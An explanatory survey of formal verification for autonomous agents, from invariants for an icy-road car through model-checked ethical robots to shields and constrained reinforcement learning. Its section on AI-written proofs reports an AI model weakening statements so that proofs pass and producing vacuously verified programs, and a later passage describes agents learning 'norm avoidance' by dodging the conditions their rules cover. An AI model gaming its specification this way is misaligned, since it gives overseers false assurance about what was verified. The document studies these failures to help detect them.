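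The car can brake much harder before it reaches the ice than on it. At 5 m/s², or 18 km/h per second, it slows from 100 to 30 km/h in 3.9 seconds and 70 metres. Assume that whenever there is ice, a road sensor's warning has been on for at least five seconds. The car never exceeds 100 km/h, starts braking within a second of the warning, and, once it has slowed to 30 km/h, stays at or below that speed until the warning ends.

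The ice rule alone isn't inductive for this design, because it permits a speed of 100 four seconds into a warning, with ice a second away. If *t* is the number of seconds the warning has been on, the designer can instead prove that the speed is always at most 100 and that, from *t* = 1 onwards:

speed ≤ max(30, 100 − 18(*t* − 1))

Each second of braking lowers the speed by 18 and the bound by at most 18, so the condition still holds after every step. At *t* = 5 the bound is 30, and ice cannot appear earlier, so the ice rule holds. This proves the original rule only for runs in which the warning comes in time. If ice appears with no warning, the proof doesn't even guarantee that the car will brake.

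**Drive slowly whenever ice is possible.** The designer could limit the car to 30 whenever the temperature is 3 °C or lower. If ice never forms above 3 °C, a car that keeps this rule also keeps the original one. But the car can't control the temperature any more than it can control the ice, so a car doing 100 when the temperature drops to 3 °C breaks the new rule in the same way it broke the old one.

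The change is still worthwhile, because air usually cools slowly. The designer can require the car to start slowing down at 4 °C and assume that the air takes at least five seconds to cool the last degree. This is still an assumption about warnings, but it is more believable than assuming that a sensor will always detect ice in advance. Only a constant limit of 30 requires no assumption about the weather, and it would make an hour's drive at 100 take three hours and 20 minutes.

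**Require braking from the moment ice appears.** This is the braking version of the ice rule again, now with steps of one second:

G(weather = ice → speed′ ≤ max(30, speed − 3.6))

The car can obey this rule from any speed, provided the tyres allow it to slow by 1 m/s². Induction on the number of seconds then proves that a car which meets ice at 100 is doing at most 30 after 20 seconds of unbroken ice. Some formal traffic rules similarly give a car time to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in.

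The proof doesn't show that the first 350 metres are safe. If the ice is patchy, the car may speed up between patches and never slow to 30. On ice so slippery that the car can slow by only 0.5 m/s², it can't obey the rule, so a better rule would require it to brake as hard as its tyres allow.

A designer can combine the warning with the duty to brake. The car then keeps the original rule whenever the warning works, and a proof still covers what it does when the warning fails.

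### When a proof fails

If PVS doesn't find a proof, the rule may still be true. First-order logic is semi-decidable, so a program can eventually find a proof of any formula that follows from the assumptions, but no program can recognise every formula that doesn't follow. If a search has run for an hour without finding a proof, the designer can't tell whether it needs more time or whether no proof exists.

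Mermet and Simon list three possible causes of a failure:

1. The obligation is true but has no proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements of arithmetic are like this.
2. The obligation has a proof, but the prover doesn't find it.
3. The obligation is false because of a mistake in the specification.

They expect most failures to come from mistakes, because they designed the obligations to suit the standard strategies of automatic provers. Their earlier paper *A new proof system to verify GDT agents* revised the templates for generating obligations so that provers could handle more of the obligations.

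In one case study, a producer turns wheat into flour and puts it on a shelf with room for two pounds. A consumer takes two pounds of flour at a time to make bread. The producer starts work only if there are fewer than two pounds on the shelf. It first uses up a pound of wheat, then adds a pound of flour.

The program generated 18 obligations, and PVS failed to prove two of them. One was that the producer's plan raises the amount of flour on the shelf by exactly one pound. PVS could not show that the amount just before the delivery was the same as when the producer started, because another agent could use the shelf in between. The other was that the delivery respects the limit of two pounds.

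With two producers, this is a real bug. Both can find one pound on the shelf, start work, and add a pound each, which makes three and breaks the limit. With one producer and one consumer, the bug never occurs. The consumer takes flour only when there are two pounds on the shelf, and the producer doesn't start work then, so neither disturbs the other. The proof obligations are the same however many agents there are, so the same two proofs fail for both systems, even though the second never breaks the limit.

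GDT4MAS has an operator that locks chosen variables while an agent carries out a plan. Locking the shelf would stop the producers from interfering with each other, but a car cannot keep the weather from changing.

When a proof fails, the designer can look for values that make the obligation false, as with the car that accelerates from 30 on ice. If there are any, and the agent can reach a state with those values, the design is wrong. If the agent can't reach such a state, the invariant probably needs strengthening.

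### Rules that never apply

A successful proof can also be worthless, because a car that never drives on ice keeps a rule limiting its speed on ice no matter how fast it goes. Logicians call the rule vacuously true in that case.

This can happen by accident. A designer might forget to include ice among the possible values of the weather, or make two assumptions that contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. An AI system had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The system restricted x to natural numbers, none of which satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

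A simple vacuity check is to replace the rule's requirement with something impossible and try the proof again. For the ice rule, the new formula is G(weather = ice → false), which means ice never occurs. If the prover also proves this formula, the original proof did not depend on the limit of 30.

If the prover fails to prove that ice never occurs, ice may still be impossible, since provers also fail on true formulas. Finding a witness, a run of the model in which the context arises, is safer. Mermet and Simon's software can execute a specification by activating the agents at random, and a designer could use it to look for a witness.

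A run in which the toy car meets ice at its first step, while still parked, is a weak witness, because a parked car keeps the speed limit whatever its software does. For the car with the warning system, a better witness is a run in which the warning comes on at 100 km/h and ice follows five seconds later, because it shows that the proof covers the case the designer was worried about.

### Proofs written by AI

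Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work required has fallen sharply. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

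EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 test programs that use the libraries and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. They assume a particular model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bugs.

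Claude has written proofs to verify 123 open source libraries. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude also wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results.

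Nobody has to read the whole proof, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same method would work for the ice rule. A model could suggest any number of guards and inductive conditions, and the checker would reject those that don't work.

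The checker can't determine whether the formula is the right one. Keles argues that people still have to review the definitions, the model of the system and the choice of properties to prove. He would like engineers to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verified but Vacuous* that an accepted proof can cover very little. They had Claude write ten programs for each of 164 small tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier and "ensures" clauses that state what a piece of code must achieve. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" clause, so it had checked little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in the specification.

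Part of the explanation is that the prompt, taken from an earlier study, contained an example with no ensures clause. A clause can also be meaningful without referring to the specification. But even in a system that rejected every program without such a reference, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

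Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI model rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. For the icy road, it could add the assumption that ice appears only when the car is doing 30 or less. The prover would then accept the ice rule, and the rule would pass a simple vacuity check because the car does meet ice in some runs. Somebody has to read the assumptions to catch the mistake.

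## How are rule sets and agents' choices checked by exhaustive search?

Mermet and Simon chose theorem proving because the actions of several agents can interleave in too many ways to search. An exhaustive search becomes practical if it covers only the decision-making component. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013) that this component rarely uses exact sensor readings. In a car, for example, the control software handles continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, while the decision-making agent may receive only a yes-or-no signal for ice. A model checker can try all 1,024 combinations of ten such signals.

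Fisher and colleagues verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs, not whether the choice turns out well. They argue that no model of the world is exact enough to predict every outcome. They add that we judge people similarly, by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. A car that passes this check never speeds up on a road it believes to be icy, but it may still skid on ice that its sensors missed.

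### A robot that predicts outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this approach to a robot meant to stop people from falling into a hole. Before the robot acts, its consequence engine simulates each available action and scores the result for each human and for the robot. Someone who stays safe might score 0, someone in a collision 4, and someone who falls into the hole 10. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total for the humans and, if several tie, those with the lowest score for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its destination. It may get in a person's way, even at the risk of a collision, to keep them out of the hole.

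Winfield and others had already tested a version of this design on small physical robots, some of which stood in for humans. With one human in danger, the robot rescued that human every time. With two in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the design so that the model checker AJPF could search it. AJPF executes the agent's program, rather than a separate model of it, and tries every possible course of events. The physical world has too many states for this, so they replaced it with a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

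AJPF confirmed that the robot always reaches its destination. It couldn't confirm that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. This property held for both humans.

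A second model checker, PRISM, calculated that the first human never falls into the hole but the second does with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move always takes it to a far corner, and whenever both humans are in danger, the hole blocks its way to the second one. The condition "it has a safe path" is then false, so the property holds even though the robot doesn't save that human.

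The paper also reports a check of the consequence engine by itself, without the grid. The engine chose among four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action has 2⁴ = 16 possible results, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole, all the other actions would have done so too. Whenever it selected one that would put the robot in the hole, every other action would have put the robot or a human in the hole or caused a human to collide with something. The engine therefore follows the intended priorities. The paper gives no state counts or running times for these checks.

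### An aircraft that ranks its plans

An unmanned aircraft normally follows the Rules of the Air, the traffic law for aircraft, but sometimes none of its lawful plans works. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent for such cases. When its own plans run out, the agent obtains new ones from a separate planning program, which labels each plan with the principles it might violate. Each principle has a severity, and the agent compares plans in much the same way as Drechsler and Plump's program. It prefers the plan whose worst violation is less severe, and uses the lesser violations to break ties. Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land:

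| Plan | Principles at risk, with severity |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because of the violation of severity 5. It then prefers the road over the other field because that field has an additional violation of severity 3.

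For the verification, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a turn to the right, but the intruder remains on a collision course. The planner offers a left turn, which breaks the turning rule (severity 2), an emergency landing (severities 2, 3 and 4) and a return to base (severity 4). In the model, the intruder can appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF tries every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. It checked one property for each of the four principles:

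G(the chosen plan violates this principle → every other untried plan violates this one or another at least as severe)

All four properties hold. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

These properties compare only the worst violations, so they don't establish that the agent makes the best choice. Once the left turn has failed, an agent that chose the emergency landing would satisfy all four properties, since the return to base also risks a violation of severity 4. But the landing adds violations of severity 2 and 3, so the agent ranks it last. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

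Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a test from this work with four possible landing sites: the three above and an empty field. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it can't use the empty field.

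### Choosing the least bad option

Mermet and Simon object that this kind of system applies ethics only when the agent compares its options. They are right about the 2013 aircraft, which uses its principles only when no ordinary plan is available, because Dennis and colleagues assume that ordinary plans are already ethical. The robot's consequence engine examines every action, but it looks only one action ahead, so it can't avoid situations where every remaining option is bad.

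Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h meets ice without warning. Every option breaks the 30 km/h limit for ice, so if the car brakes as hard as it can, it has chosen the least bad option and passes the check, however recklessly it was driving before. It still fails G(weather = ice → speed ≤ 30), which requires a speed of at most 30 on ice even when no option achieves it.

But a car that accelerates on the ice also violates this invariant, and only comparing the options distinguishes it from the car that brakes. A designer could therefore use both kinds of property, proving the invariant for runs in which the car gets a warning and proving that the car picks the least bad option in the others.

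The agent can also choose only from the options it has. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added a planner that proposes new options, such as places where the robot can intercept a person walking towards danger. Their robot ranks its options by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting the robot itself third. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but don't recommend them as a code of ethics.

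The model checker tried every combination of judgements about which of two or three options was better under each law. According to Dennis and Fisher, the robot selected an option that violated the third law only if all the others violated the first or second. The judgements come from a simulation outside the verified component. If the simulation underestimates a danger, the robot can choose the wrong option without violating any property the model checker verified. Dennis, Fisher and their co-workers have used the same method to check decisions by spacecraft and road vehicles.

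### What to verify when people disagree

People disagree about many moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. An engineer can't verify that a machine gives the right answer if nobody knows what that is. Dennis and Fisher identify two kinds of property that an engineer can verify anyway:

- The program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the option that the theory ranks highest.
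- The program makes the right choice in specific scenarios where the right choice is clear.

They show why the scenarios are needed with a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People can't find their way out in the dark, so turning on the lights was a means to the evacuation. The doctrine therefore ruled out the evacuation because of the cost of lighting. (The published model breaks a second condition as well. It lists the lights being on as an intended effect, and the doctrine forbids intending a bad one.)

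The program applied the doctrine correctly, so only a scenario would reveal the mistake. The conditional invariant to check is G(fire → evacuate), which should hold by day and by night.

Some people argue that verification is unnecessary if those affected by a system approve its values and their order. Dennis and Fisher reply that the smart home model looked straightforward, yet many people would have missed the problem in it. Its designers couldn't agree on a repair at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to anything.

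### Rules for lawyers and ethicists to write

An agent can also go wrong because its rules contradict each other or don't mean what their authors intended. The people best placed to write such rules are often lawyers and ethicists who don't use temporal logic. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a language for them called SLEEC, after the initials of those five concerns. Its rules have the same "when … then" form as those of Calinescu and colleagues, with optional deadlines and exceptions. Here is one for a robot that helps a physically impaired person get dressed and also watches for falls:

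```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

A program translates each rule into a process, which describes what events can happen and in what order. The notation for processes, tock-CSP, represents time by an event called *tock*, which here marks the passing of one second. The process for the rule about falls works as follows:

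1. Wait until the user falls.
2. Before any time passes, read whether the user assents to support calls and whether there is an emergency.
3. If there is an emergency, require nothing and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, if the user doesn't assent, require nothing and go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, allow at most 60 tocks before the robot calls support, then go back to step 1.

The process tests the emergency first because, in a chain of exceptions, the last one that applies takes precedence. But step 3 can't be what the experts wanted. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule as requiring the user's assent if there is no emergency, which suggests that in an emergency the robot should call without it. In their language, however, an exception with no response of its own cancels the whole rule:

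| | User assents | User doesn't assent |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency | Call within a minute | Nothing required |
| Emergency | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The robot must call support for someone who has fallen but is in no great danger, yet may ignore someone whose life is at risk. Changing the last line to "unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes" would fix this. The mistake comes from the ambiguity of "unless" that Troquard and colleagues described. Testing a scenario with an emergency would reveal it, but comparing the rule with other rules might not. Calinescu and colleagues corrected a similar exception in their care robot's rule about assent.

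SLEEC is better for requiring responses to events than for setting permanent limits. Every rule begins with an event, so a designer can't write G(weather = ice → speed ≤ 30) directly. The nearest equivalent might be "when IceDetected then SpeedReduced within 20 seconds". Once the car has slowed down, this rule has no effect until the car detects ice again, so the car may speed up on the same stretch of ice. The language can forbid an event, such as accelerating, but only for a fixed time.

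### Conflicting and redundant rules

To find conflicts, the tool runs the processes for two rules side by side. A model checker called FDR then searches for a point where no event is possible, or where nothing can happen except the passing of time. Take two rules for a firefighting drone. If its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, it must go home within a minute. If it sounds its alarm, it must not go home for five minutes. FDR found this counterexample:

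| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The battery becomes critical at 20 °C, so the drone must go home within 60 seconds |
| 13 seconds | The drone sounds its alarm, so it must not go home for the next 300 seconds |
| 60 seconds | The first rule requires the drone to go home now and the second forbids it |

FDR examines every partial run that the rules allow. Finding one run that satisfies both rules wouldn't be enough, because the drone satisfies them easily if its battery never runs low. This check is stricter than the description by Getir Yaman and colleagues, who call rules conflicting when no implementation can satisfy them together. The drone could satisfy both rules by going home before it sounds the alarm.

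The translation can also create conflicts that are hard to see in the English. In another pair of rules, one requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound its alarm, with no deadline for either. Until its required response occurs, a rule blocks the other events it mentions. Both rules mention both events, as responses to different conditions, so each blocks the response the other requires.

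The tool compares rules only in pairs. The experts who tried it liked this because working through a large set's problems all at once can be overwhelming. But three rules can conflict even if every pair is compatible. Suppose the drone must sound its alarm before going home, go home before filing a report, and file the report before sounding its alarm. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

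A rule is redundant if another rule already requires everything it does. For example, one rule for the drone requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. The designer can delete the first rule because the second already covers it.

### The drone and the dressing robot

Five experts, from fields including law, ethics and psychology, wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues added rules of their own, ran the consistency checks and discussed the results with the experts. They then checked each design against the revised rules that applied to it.

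| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the reported conflicts and redundancies were real. The evidence about the designs is more limited, since it comes from only seven rules. Most of the other rules refer to abilities that the experts had imagined for future versions.

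When its battery is critical, the drone should go home, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is very high, in which case it should sound its alarm instead. The drone violated this rule because its design sends it home without checking again whether anyone is there.

The dressing robot violated a rule about abandoned dressing, which says that the user has two minutes to agree to try again and that the robot should call support only if they don't agree by then. In the counterexample, the user has also fallen. The design requires the robot to call support within a minute of the fall, but the rule about abandoned dressing forbids the call for up to two minutes. An expert thought the one-minute deadline was too strict and agreed to relax it. But the rule about falls contains the same deadline, so a slower design would violate that rule unless the experts changed it too.

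The consistency check found no conflict between these two rules, because the robot can obey both if the user agrees to try again within the first minute. But the robot can't make the user agree, and someone who has just fallen may not want to talk about getting dressed.

### Longer deadlines, longer searches

The checks against the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds (about 14 minutes) for four of the dressing robot's rules. Checking a set of rules for conflicts and redundancies was slower, taking at most 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) with the original deadlines. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 pairs, but the tool skips pairs with no events in common, leaving 49 to check.

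Getir Yaman and colleagues then lengthened all the deadlines to see how the checking time would grow. The checks took up to an hour and a half with deadlines twice as long, and more than five hours with deadlines four times as long. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs didn't finish within the six-hour limit. Readings such as the temperature can change at every tock, so each extra second adds many possible states.

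A slower clock would help. For deadlines of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, one tock could stand for 30 seconds, so the longest deadline would take 4 tocks instead of 120. The tool doesn't do this yet.

The experts also asked for explanations of what causes each conflict. Many agents learn or adapt after deployment, so engineers can't fully verify them in advance. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to extend their method to decisions an agent makes while running, which is also when the guardrails proposed by Calinescu and colleagues operate.

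## What can be guaranteed when perception and decisions are learned?

A car usually recognises ice with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort images or sensor readings into categories such as "ice" and "no ice". Nobody can prove that a classifier never misses ice, because there is no formula for what ice looks like. The part of the car that decides how to drive may also be learned, in which case it has no tree of goals or list of plans for an engineer to verify.

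### A missed patch of ice

Suppose an engineer has proved the belief version of the ice rule, G(detected → slow), where "slow" means that the car is doing at most 30 km/h or braking towards it. If the classifier misses a patch of ice, the car can still cross it at 100 km/h, which violates the factual version, G(ice → slow).

How often this happens depends on the miss rate and on how much ice the car meets. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of icy stretches and the car crosses 200 of them in a winter:

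- The expected number of misses is 200 × 0.01 = 2.
- The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.
- A fleet of 10,000 such cars can expect 20,000 misses.

The 87% figure holds only if the misses are independent, which is doubtful. A car that misses black ice on a bridge in the morning will probably miss it again on the way home. In the extreme case, 1% of the cars miss all 200 stretches and the rest miss none, and the fleet's total is still 20,000. Taking more pictures may not help much. If a car misses the ice in 10% of images and the errors are independent, it will miss the ice in all ten images only once in ten billion times. But if the ice looks like wet asphalt, the car can miss it in all ten together.

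The proof is still useful because it shows that every violation of G(ice → slow) is a missed detection. In any state that breaks the rule, there is ice and the car isn't slow, so by the proved formula *detected* must be false. Halving the misses therefore halves the maximum number of violations. Without the proof, the car might also speed up on ice it had detected, and no test of the classifier would reveal that.

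An engineer can reduce the misses by making the classifier report ice on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. If the classifier reports ice on 0.5% of 20,000 dry stretches, the car slows down unnecessarily 100 times.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, which determines what it does in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, bind such an agent to a rule with a shield. They build the shield from a safety property in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a coarse, finite model of how the environment can respond to the agent:

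1. Combine the property and the abstraction into a game. At each turn, the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses an action.
2. Find the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
3. While the agent learns and afterwards, allow only actions that keep the game in the winning region.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never fill up completely or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill the tank from 94.

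A shield for the icy road would work the same way. Suppose a warning always comes on at least five steps before any ice. The toy car can lose 50 km/h in five steps, so the shield would keep it at or below 80 until the warning comes on, then make it brake in time. If the abstraction included no warning, the shield would keep the car at or below 30 everywhere. Both limits follow from the winning region, so the designer doesn't have to work them out.

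A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Either way, it blocks an action only if, in the abstraction, that action could make a violation unavoidable.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the water tank, and the submarine game *Seaquest*. Each shield for the robots, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to build. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training.

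This guarantee holds with certainty as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. If it does something else, such as producing ice without a warning, the game counts as won under the construction, so the shield permits every action from then on. A designer should therefore add a fallback for that case, such as braking.

The shield also needs correct information about the current state. In *Seaquest*, the learning agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield on a real car would depend on the classifier, so it would allow the car to drive fast on any ice the classifier missed.

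Shields suit prohibitions better than duties to achieve something. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot on a narrow bridge that must not push people into the river and must rescue anyone who falls in. She proposes a shield to enforce the ban on pushing, but trains the robot to carry out rescues.

### The normative supervisor

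A shield requires a model of the environment. The normative supervisor, which Neufeld and three colleagues introduced in 2021, requires only a function that lists the facts true in the current state. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works at each step:

1. Translate the facts and the norms into defeasible deontic logic.
2. Use a theorem prover to find out which actions the norms forbid.
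3. Let the agent choose its favourite among the remaining actions.
4. If the norms forbid every action, score each one by how much of the norm system it violates, and offer the agent only the least bad.

The supervisor considers only the current step. In one of Neufeld's examples, a car reaches a private road it may not enter and has to turn back, although it could have chosen a lawful route from the start.

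To address this, Neufeld also used the supervisor during training, giving the agent a penalty whenever it took an action that the prover found to be forbidden. The test was a small version of the game *Pac-Man* with one ghost, which the player can eat for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

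| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented all the violations but ruined the agent's game, because the agent had learned a strategy that involved eating the ghost. Penalties alone left about a sixth of the violations. With both the supervisor and penalties, the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it swallowed the pellet just as it collided with the ghost.

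In a larger maze, two ghosts can trap Pac-Man so that it has to eat one of them. The agent with only the supervisor ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, the agent trained with penalties ate 34, and the agent with both ate 21. A version that gave the norms strict priority over points never left its starting position.

If the facts are right, the supervisor guarantees with certainty that the agent takes a forbidden action only when the norms forbid every action. It can't guarantee that the agent avoids such situations, but a shield can if its abstraction is accurate. The supervisor's theorem prover can be replaced. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses an answer set programming system instead, also for *Pac-Man*.

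A learned policy can also apply a rule in the wrong context. When Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent trained with penalties still avoided both. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it couldn't learn a rule that depended on colour. With a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

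An agent may even learn to avoid the conditions under which a rule applies. Alcaraz (2026) warns of this "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, where an agent exploits loopholes in its norms much as agents exploit flaws in their rewards. Suppose a car earns rewards for speed and penalties for driving fast on *detected* ice. It could learn to follow lorries so closely that its camera can't see the road. The car would still satisfy G(detected → slow), but it would miss far more than 1% of the ice, so a miss rate measured before training would no longer apply.

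### Training under a constraint

A designer can also apply a moral constraint to the policy as a whole. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected penalty for neglecting duties stays below a limit. In their example, a robot takes a longer route through a library to avoid disturbing people. The detour lowers its expected reward by 15.2%, a loss they call the "price of morality". If no policy stays below the limit, they advise designers to reconsider the system. But the limit applies to an average, so the robot can stay below it and still disturb people in some runs.

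Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead set a minimum probability of following a rule. In their main example, a drone carries a heart to a hospital in high winds, and each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The shortest route crosses a playground, where an accident could expose children to biohazardous material. The drone must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. No policy could meet a requirement of 100%, because in this wind even the most careful one avoids the playground with a probability of only 99.8%.

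One verification method uses an unusual definition of obligation, under which an agent ought to bring something about if its optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward, does so. To check an obligation, the program finds the optimal policy, removes all other actions from the model, and uses a model checker to calculate the probability that the agent keeps the rule. This took at most about 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states. Under this definition, a car rewarded only for arriving early may have no obligation to slow down on ice. A designer can therefore use the check to find out whether the rewards lead to the behaviour the rule requires, but not whether the rule is justified.

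The drone's optimal policy fails the check, so a second algorithm adjusts it in small steps:

- If the probability of avoiding the playground is below 75%, change the policy in the direction that raises this probability fastest.
- Otherwise, change it in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

The drone's expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, and its probability of avoiding the playground eventually oscillated around 75%. Because that probability is sometimes slightly too low, the designer has to check the final policy before using it. The check gives an exact probability for the model, but a policy that passes can still take the drone across the playground on one flight in four.

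The algorithm did less well when the agent had to discover the rewards. In 24 random grid worlds, the average probability of keeping a similar rule levelled off below the minimum. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a shield to prevent violations while the agent explored. They also trained agents behind the shield to pursue only rewards. Without it, these agents would have kept the rule less than 20% of the time on average, so a shield can prevent violations without the agent learning to avoid them.

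Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to keep the policy compliant at every step. They start with a policy that meets the minimum probability of success, then go through the states one by one. In each, they consider only actions that keep the probability at or above that minimum, and switch to one of these if it raises the expected reward. They give a proof that every policy along the way is compliant and that the process ends when no single permissible change would improve the policy.

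The part about compliance appears to be wrong, because the published algorithm checks each state separately against the minimum for the whole journey. Suppose a car must get home without skidding with a probability of at least 80%. The first half of the journey is safe 80% of the time, and the second half, on a gritted road, is always safe. At the halfway point, the algorithm would accept a faster road that is safe 80% of the time, since that meets the minimum. But the whole journey would then be safe only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Recalculating the probability from the start of the journey before each change would fix this.

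Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two known models with four and six states, small enough that the best policy can be found by trying every policy. The algorithm found the best policy for the smaller model but got stuck on a worse one for the larger. Adding random changes helped, but for one of the two rules tested on the larger model, at most 42 runs in 100 reached the best policy.

### Measured risk on real roads

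Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving agent called EthicAR on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. They calculated the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The agent earned rewards for progress and comfort, and was trained to keep a separate ethical cost below a limit. This cost combined the average risk, the differences in risk between road users, and the worst possible harm. Because dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, they were replayed more often during training.

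In 75 scenes the agent had not seen before, the average risk to others was 0.071 with the strictest limit, compared with 0.398 for an agent trained without an ethical cost. The risk to the car also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. In one scene, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the other agents tried to overtake.

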